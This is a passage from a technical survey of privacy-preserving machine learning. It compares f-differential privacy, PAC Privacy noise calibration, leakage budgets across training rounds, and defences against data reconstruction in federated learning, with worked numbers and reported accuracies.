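Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Privacy–Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy*, apply such curves to training without a server. In one of their two methods, a single copy of the model travels through the network. Whoever holds it takes some gradient steps with added noise, then passes it to a random neighbour. The adversary is one participant, who sees the model only when it arrives. For each pair of participants, the accounting has four steps:

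1. Calculate how likely the model is to reach the observer for the first time after one step, two steps and so on.
2. Find the error curve for each arrival time. If the loss function is strongly convex, later arrivals reveal less, because more noise has accumulated. For neural networks the method doesn't count this benefit.
3. Combine the curves, weighted by the probabilities from step 1.
4. Compose the result over the number of visits the observer is likely to receive.

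A more precise calculation shows that less noise is enough for the same guarantee, which improves the model. The test accuracy on MNIST, with δ = 10⁻⁵, was:

| Network | ε | Earlier (Rényi) accounting | f-differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone connected | 10 | 86.7% | 89.1% |
| Everyone connected | 5 | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Sparse but well mixed | 10 | 79.7% | 85.4% |
| Sparse but well mixed | 5 | 64.7% | 79.2% |

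Part of the gain comes from calculating arrival times exactly, which alone raised the earlier method's accuracy to 70.6% in the last row.

The guarantee covers a single observer, so participants who pool their observations may learn more. It also has a small chance of failing, because the model may visit the observer unusually often. Li, Su and colleagues consider this minor, but by their formula, keeping the chance below 10⁻⁵ with 256 participants and 10,000 steps means allowing for at least seven times the average number of visits. Counting the actual visits avoids the problem.

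Their other method does cover collusion. Neighbours add shared noise that cancels in the total, like the pairwise noise in an earlier section, and each participant also adds independent noise with variance σ². With m honest participants and updates clipped to length Δ, they obtain

μ² = Δ² [1/(mσ²) + (1 − 1/m)/(σ² + λτ²)],

where τ² is the variance of the shared noise and λ measures how well the honest participants are connected. (λ should be the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian matrix, although the paper calls it the second-largest.)

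With nine honest participants and σ = Δ, μ is 1 without shared noise and approaches 1/3 as the shared noise grows, so the bound on leakage falls from 0.5 toward 0.056 nats. Without independent noise, μ is infinite because the sum is exact. The formula covers one round. If each round uses fresh noise, μ grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

### What each guarantee assumes and promises

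| Guarantee | Assumes | Promises | Still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information under one prior | The data follow that prior; the adversary has only the stated view | A limit on average leakage | Full disclosure of rare records |
| Conditional mutual information, maximised over records and priors | Nothing about the data; the adversary may know all other records | A limit on average leakage about any one record | Full disclosure with small probability; high leakage about groups |
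| ε-differential privacy | Nothing about the data | No output changes the odds between two values of a record by more than e^ε, given the others | Inference from correlated records; leakage that adds up over the dataset |
| Approximate differential privacy (ε, δ) | Nothing about the data | Nearly the same, with an exception of size δ | Full disclosure with probability δ |
| Other participants' updates as the only noise | Random Gaussian weights; enough variation in every relevant direction | Approximate differential privacy for one record in one round | Exact disclosure if a record adds a new direction |
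| Local noise and shuffling | A trusted shuffler; noise from every participant | Average leakage about one input that falls as 1/n | Inference from correlated inputs |
| Pairwise f-differential privacy | One observer who doesn't collude | A minimum error rate in telling neighbouring datasets apart | More leakage to observers who pool their views |
| f-differential privacy with shared noise | A limited number of colluding participants; well-connected honest ones | The same, against the colluding group | More leakage if too many collude |

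## Choosing noise to meet a leakage target

For a single Gaussian value, solving the noise formula gives the noise variance needed to meet a leakage target. But a gradient or a trained model has thousands of coordinates, and their joint distribution is usually unknown. A designer can instead measure how much the output varies when the data change, and add just enough noise to hide that variation.

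### PAC Privacy as an algorithm

Xiao and Devadas call their version PAC Privacy, after the "probably approximately correct" theory of learning. It treats training as a black box. The owner of the data has a pool of records, and the secret is a dataset drawn from it at random, for example half of the records. The owner then

1. draws many datasets from the pool in the same way;
2. runs the training procedure on each and records the outputs;
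3. calculates the outputs' covariance matrix, which gives the directions in which they vary and the variance λᵢ in each;
4. chooses Gaussian noise with variance σᵢ² in direction i;
5. draws the real dataset, trains on it, and publishes the result plus noise.

If the procedure itself uses no randomness, the leakage in nats is at most

½ Σᵢ ln(1 + λᵢ/σᵢ²) ≤ ½ Σᵢ λᵢ/σᵢ².

Like the noise formula for a single value, the first bound holds for outputs of any distribution. The second is looser but easier to work with. Setting it equal to a target of v nats and minimising the total noise variance gives

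σᵢ² = √λᵢ (√λ₁ + … + √λ_d) / (2v).

Suppose the output has two coordinates with variances 4 and 0.01, and the target is 0.5 nats. The square roots are 2 and 0.1, which add up to 2.1. The table compares this shaped noise with equal noise in both directions:

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Total noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped noise | 4.2 | 0.21 | 4.41 |
| Equal noise | 4.01 | 4.01 | 8.02 |

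Both designs add about the same noise to the first coordinate, but the equal-noise design also adds noise with variance 4.01 to a coordinate that hardly varies and needs much less. By the logarithmic bound, the actual leakage is at most 0.36 nats with shaped noise and 0.35 nats with equal noise. Solving that bound numerically for the noise that meets the target would lower the total noise variance to 2.72 with shaped noise and 4.69 with equal noise.

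The difference can be much larger in high dimensions. If an output with 1,000 coordinates varies in only one direction, with variance 4, shaped noise needs a total variance of 4 and equal noise needs 4,000.

Xiao and Devadas also give a simpler method that covers randomized training. It measures the average squared distance between the outputs from pairs of datasets and adds equal noise to every coordinate, in proportion to that average. This needs fewer runs, but the total noise in the two-coordinate example would be 16.04. They compared the methods on the average of a random half of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. To meet a target of 1 nat, the noise needed an average length of 0.28 with the shaped method and 3.94 with the simpler one. A worst-case calculation, which assumed only that pixel values lie between 0 and 1, required 17.7.

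They also trained a network with 24,790 weights on half of the MNIST digits. With a leakage target of 1 nat, shaped noise reduced its accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%. This target limits what an attacker learns about the whole selection of 35,000 images, but 1 nat would be enough to reveal with certainty whether one particular image was used.

### What the guarantee needs

The owner must be able to sample from the data's distribution. A hospital with only one dataset can create the necessary uncertainty by training on a random half of its records, but the model then learns from less data.

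It also needs enough runs to estimate the variation. For the simpler method, the required number of pairs is 8r⁴ ln(1/γ)/c², where r is the maximum length of the output, 1 − γ is the confidence and c is a safety margin added to the measured squared distance. With r = 1, c = 0.1 and 99% confidence, this is about 3,700 pairs. For shaped noise, the number also grows with the number of coordinates, and the formula contains a constant whose value Xiao and Devadas don't give. If the variances in different directions are too similar, their algorithm uses equal noise instead.

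The guarantee protects the selection of records, not facts about the whole pool. Suppose every patient in the pool has an infection and the hospital publishes the infection rate in a random half. The rate is 100% for every possible half, so the algorithm adds no noise. Anyone who knows who is in the pool learns that they are all infected. The leakage about the selection is still zero, because the definition assumes that the attacker already knows the records in the pool.

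Sridhar, Xiao and Devadas (2024) applied PAC Privacy to four standard methods, including random forests and K-means clustering, using a faster algorithm for finding shaped noise. This algorithm avoids estimating the whole covariance matrix, according to MIT's *New method efficiently safeguards sensitive AI training data*. Algorithms whose output changes little between datasets need less noise, so *Privacy-Conscious Algorithm Design via PAC Privacy* (Sridhar, Zhu and Devadas) proposes choosing an algorithm's settings and its privacy budget together.

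### Dividing a budget over rounds

Training releases something in every round. By the chain rule, the total leakage about the secret S from the releases R₁, …, R_T is

I(S; R₁, …, R_T) = Σₜ I(S; Rₜ | R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁).

A designer can therefore give each round a budget bₜ, as long as the budgets add up to the target and each one limits the conditional term for its round. In the earlier example, a hospital whose updates have length at most C adds noise of 8C and leaks at most 0.0078 nats per round. Keeping the total for 100 rounds at that level limits each round to 0.000078 nats, which requires noise of 80C. When a fixed total is split equally, the required noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

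Giving every round the same leakage budget adds more noise than necessary when the rounds' outputs have different variances. Two rounds whose outputs have variances 4 and 0.01 are mathematically the same as the two coordinates above. Giving each round 0.25 nats requires a total noise variance of 8.02. Dividing the same 0.5 nats in proportion to the outputs' standard deviations gives the rounds 0.476 and 0.024 nats and reduces the total noise variance to 4.41.

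Planning several releases together can also reduce the noise needed. Xiao and Devadas took a random 50 of 100 hospital patients and considered publishing their average age and weight in one release and their average blood pressure in another. Noise for the two releases, at 0.5 nats each, had a combined length of 7.32. Treating them as one release with a target of 1 nat reduced this to 4.57. *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) also notes that adding up separate budgets is conservative and reduces accuracy, and proposes finding tighter bounds by optimisation.

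If the owner fixes all releases in advance and adds fresh noise to each, it can calibrate the noise for each release separately. The releases are then independent given the secret, so I(S;R₂|R₁) is never larger than I(S;R₂). Xiao and Devadas write that the sum of the separate leakages can fail to bound the total even with independent randomness, but this can happen only if a later release depends on an earlier one other than through the secret.

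Such dependence is normal in training, because the server chooses each model after seeing earlier updates. Suppose the secret is one of 128 equally likely datasets, and earlier answers have narrowed it down to two. The attacker asks a question whose answer is 1 for one of these two datasets and 0 for all 127 others. Under the original distribution, the answer has a variance of 0.0078, so an owner who ignores the earlier answers adds little noise. For the attacker, the two remaining datasets are equally likely, so the variance is 0.25. If the leakage budget is small, the answer leaks about 32 times as much as the owner intended.

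Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, solve this by making the owner keep track of what the attacker could have learned. After every release, the owner

1. updates the probability of each possible dataset by Bayes' rule, as a perfectly informed attacker would;
2. recalculates the variance of the next output under these new probabilities;
3. adds enough noise to keep the leakage within that round's budget.

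Each conditional term then stays within its budget, so the total leakage is at most the sum of the budgets, even if the attacker chooses every question to extract as much as possible. Earlier methods for adaptive questions about a fixed secret either gave a bound that grew with the square of the number of rounds or required worst-case noise.

Zhu and colleagues say the method would also work for gradient descent, though they tested it only on predictions. With 128 possible datasets, a hospital would have to compute 128 gradients in every round.

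### Predictions and generated text

In those tests, Zhu and colleagues divided the data into 128 overlapping subsets, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and trained a model on each subset. They picked one subset at random as the secret. For every query, all 128 models predict a label, and the system adds noise to the answer of the model trained on the secret subset, according to how much the models disagree. It publishes only the label with the highest value after the noise is added.

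If the models are unanimous, the answer reveals nothing about which subset is the secret and needs no noise. If even one of them disagrees, a very small budget requires so much noise that the system practically tosses a coin between the two labels. This explains why accuracy stops falling once the budget is small enough:

| Task | All data, no noise | One subset, no noise | 2⁻⁸ nats per query | 2⁻³² nats per query |
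|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 87.4% | 87.2% | 86.7% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of images) | 97.4% | 95.8% | 93.5% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes of images) | 84.0% | 77.8% | 75.6% | 56.1% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 87.1% | 85.1% | 84.5% | 69.1% |

At 2⁻³² nats per query, a million queries leak at most 0.00023 nats. An attacker who starts with even odds can then guess a person's membership correctly at most 51.08% of the time, by the relative-entropy bound on guessing. At 2⁻⁸ nats per query, the limit is 91% after 100 queries.

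Zhu and colleagues also attacked the system with the best possible decision rule, using up to a million queries drawn from the training data. At 2⁻²⁰ nats per query, the attacker was right 52.5% of the time, although the bound no longer ruled out a 100% success rate. At 2⁻¹² nats, the attacker identified all members after about 600,000 queries. The attacker didn't optimise its choice of queries, so a better attack could come closer to the bound.

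The owner can also train a new model on the private predictions and publish it. Zhu and colleagues used private predictions to label 210,000 public images, kept the roughly 84,000 labels that the noise was unlikely to have changed, and trained a model that reached 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new model is more accurate than the private predictions themselves, and the limit on membership inference is 50.49% however often people query it.

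In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) extend the method to text. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 small on 128 overlapping subsets of Wikipedia articles. At each step, the 128 versions vote on the next token (a word or part of one). All versions sample with the same random numbers, so they disagree only if their probabilities differ. With a leakage budget of 2⁻³² nats per token, the system kept 74% of the improvement from fine-tuning. The measured leakage was about 17% of the budget.

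Their test with a memorised string shows the same limitation as the infection example. They made some of the models memorise a string, then tried to infer from the output whether the selected model was one of them. The attack did no better than chance, but the system still produced the string, about equally often whether or not the selected model had memorised it. PAC Privacy hid which kind of model was selected but not the string itself, so it would give little protection to a patient whose name and diagnosis appeared in such a string.

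*SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) applies the approach to database queries. It adds noise with variance s²/(2B) to each number it publishes, where B is the budget and s² is the number's variance over the possible datasets, given earlier answers. A query that returns c numbers leaks at most cB. *PAC to the Future* (2026) combines PAC-private systems with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs.

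### Limiting the capacity of a participant's updates

A hospital in federated learning can't easily rerun the whole training, because the result also depends on the other participants. *Defending Against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Tan, Li and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) presents a method that needs only the covariance of the participant's own data. The method treats each training round as a noisy channel from the data D to the weights the participant sends, and limits the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry.

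If the participant adds noise with variance σ² to every weight, the capacity is at most ½ Σᵢ ln(1 + λᵢ/σ²), where the λᵢ are the variances of the weights in their main directions, given the model received. This is the logarithmic bound from PAC Privacy again. The participant chooses σ² so that the bound equals a limit κ, and n rounds then leak at most nκ. For data with d coordinates, the earlier limit on reconstruction error becomes

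mean squared error ≥ e^(2h(D)/d) / (2πe) · e^(−2nκ/d).

Measuring the covariance of millions of weights in every round would take too long, so Tan and colleagues add the noise to the training data instead. The weights can't carry more information about the original data than the noisy data do. This also removes the difficulty with adaptive rounds, since the server can choose the model but can't influence the noise. They offer three rules:

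- The "natural" rule adds equal noise in every direction.
- The "white" rule makes the noise variance proportional to the data's variance, so that each direction leaks equally.
- The "personalised" rule adds more noise to chosen attributes. In photographs of faces, they used 50 times the noise variance around the eyes.

For data with variances 4 and 0.01 and a leakage limit of 0.5 nats, the natural rule adds noise of variance 2.34 to each coordinate. The white rule adds noise of variance 6.17 to the first and 0.015 to the second.

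Tan and colleagues tested the defence with the gradient-matching attack by Geiping and colleagues, on 30 images from each of four image sets. They report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher for better reconstructions. For CIFAR-10 and a small network called LeNet, the natural rule gave:

| Limit per round | Signal-to-noise ratio | Equivalent pixel error (share of the full range) |
|---|---|---|
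| No defence | 14.96 dB | 18% |
| κ = 300 nats | 11.3 dB | 27% |
| κ = 50 nats | 7.57 dB | 42% |

A blank image in the average colour would be off by about 25%, so even the weaker setting made the attack useless by this measure. But on pictures of clothing with a larger network, VGG16, the attack's reconstructions were slightly better at κ = 200 and κ = 300 than with no defence. Higher limits allowed more accurate models.

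The theory does not explain this protection, so the results show only that one attack failed. With κ = 300 and 10,000 rounds, as in the experiments, the total budget is 3 million nats. A colour image of this size has 3,072 values, so the guaranteed error contains the factor e^(−1953), which is practically zero.

The participant would get a much better guarantee by making one noisy copy of its data and never using the original again. Everything it sends would then depend on the original only through that copy, so the whole run would leak at most κ, rather than the nκ needed when it draws fresh noise in each round. For κ = 300, the factor would be e^(−0.195), or 0.82. The model would probably be less accurate, because fixed noise does not average out during training as fresh noise partly does.

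### Comparison with differentially private training

DP-SGD, the usual differentially private training method, clips each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum, equally in every direction. Zhu and colleagues cite a best accuracy of 72.3% on CIFAR-10 for differentially private training from scratch at ε = 1, compared with 87.8% for their own system's predictions. On CIFAR-100, the cited accuracy is 43.3% at ε = 3, and theirs is 56.1%. Their system could answer about 477 million queries before its upper bound on the success rate of membership inference reached 73%, the bound for ε = 1.

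Part of this advantage comes from releasing less, since DP-SGD protects the model's weights, which anyone may then use without limit. The gap reverses when public images are available. Fine-tuning with differential privacy after public pretraining reached 94.7% at ε = 1, compared with 91.9% for the model trained on private predictions, although the model trained on private predictions has the stricter limit on membership inference.

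It is fairer to compare systems that both release only predictions. Zhu and colleagues found that the accuracy of differentially private voting among models fell to that of random guessing as the number of queries grew, because the noise has to be large enough for the worst case even when all models agree. For text, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their system with PMixED, which makes predictions differentially private by moving them closer to those of a public model. With equal limits on membership inference, their system kept 98% of the gain it would have had without privacy protection, while PMixED kept at most 56%.

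These comparisons equate two privacy guarantees based only on the limit each places on membership inference. Zhu and colleagues equate a million queries at 2⁻³² nats each with ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵. But the total of 0.00023 nats would also permit a protocol that fully reveals a person's membership in one run out of 3,000, far more often than a δ of 10⁻⁵ allows.

The 128-subset design is also fragile if the attacker has side information. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the list of subsets. An attacker who also knows whether each of about 15 other people is in the selected subset can almost certainly identify it, and so learn everyone's membership without sending a query. PAC Privacy limits only what the queries add to what the attacker already knows. Differential privacy with a small ε keeps a person's membership uncertain even if the attacker knows all the other records.

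For federated learning, Tan and colleagues compared their method with DP-SGD and a variant of it, running each for 10,000 rounds. The differentially private methods protected better against membership inference and worse against reconstruction. The natural rule gave the best accuracy for a given score that weighted both kinds of protection equally. It was also much faster, since adding noise to the data lengthened training by 4–10%, while DP-SGD lengthened it by 57–485%, with the largest increase for the largest network.

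Calibrating noise to a leakage target works best when one organisation holds the data, can train many models and releases only stable outputs such as predicted labels. It also suits procedures where nobody can prove a limit on how much one record changes the result, an advantage that *Private Linear Regression with Differential Privacy and PAC Privacy* (2024) emphasises. Differential privacy is better when attackers may know most of the other records, when nobody can justify a distribution for the data, or when each person needs their own guarantee. Joint training between hospitals often meets all three conditions.

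A hospital can also use both. If it shortens its update to length at most C and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ², it can calculate a differential privacy guarantee and a leakage bound of C²/(2σ²) nats from C and σ². It can then simulate the round on many datasets drawn from a chosen distribution and measure the total variance V of the shortened update. For data from that distribution, the leakage is at most V/(2σ²) nats, which is a tenth of the first bound if V is a tenth of C². In later rounds, the hospital must measure V under the distribution conditioned on everything it has already sent.
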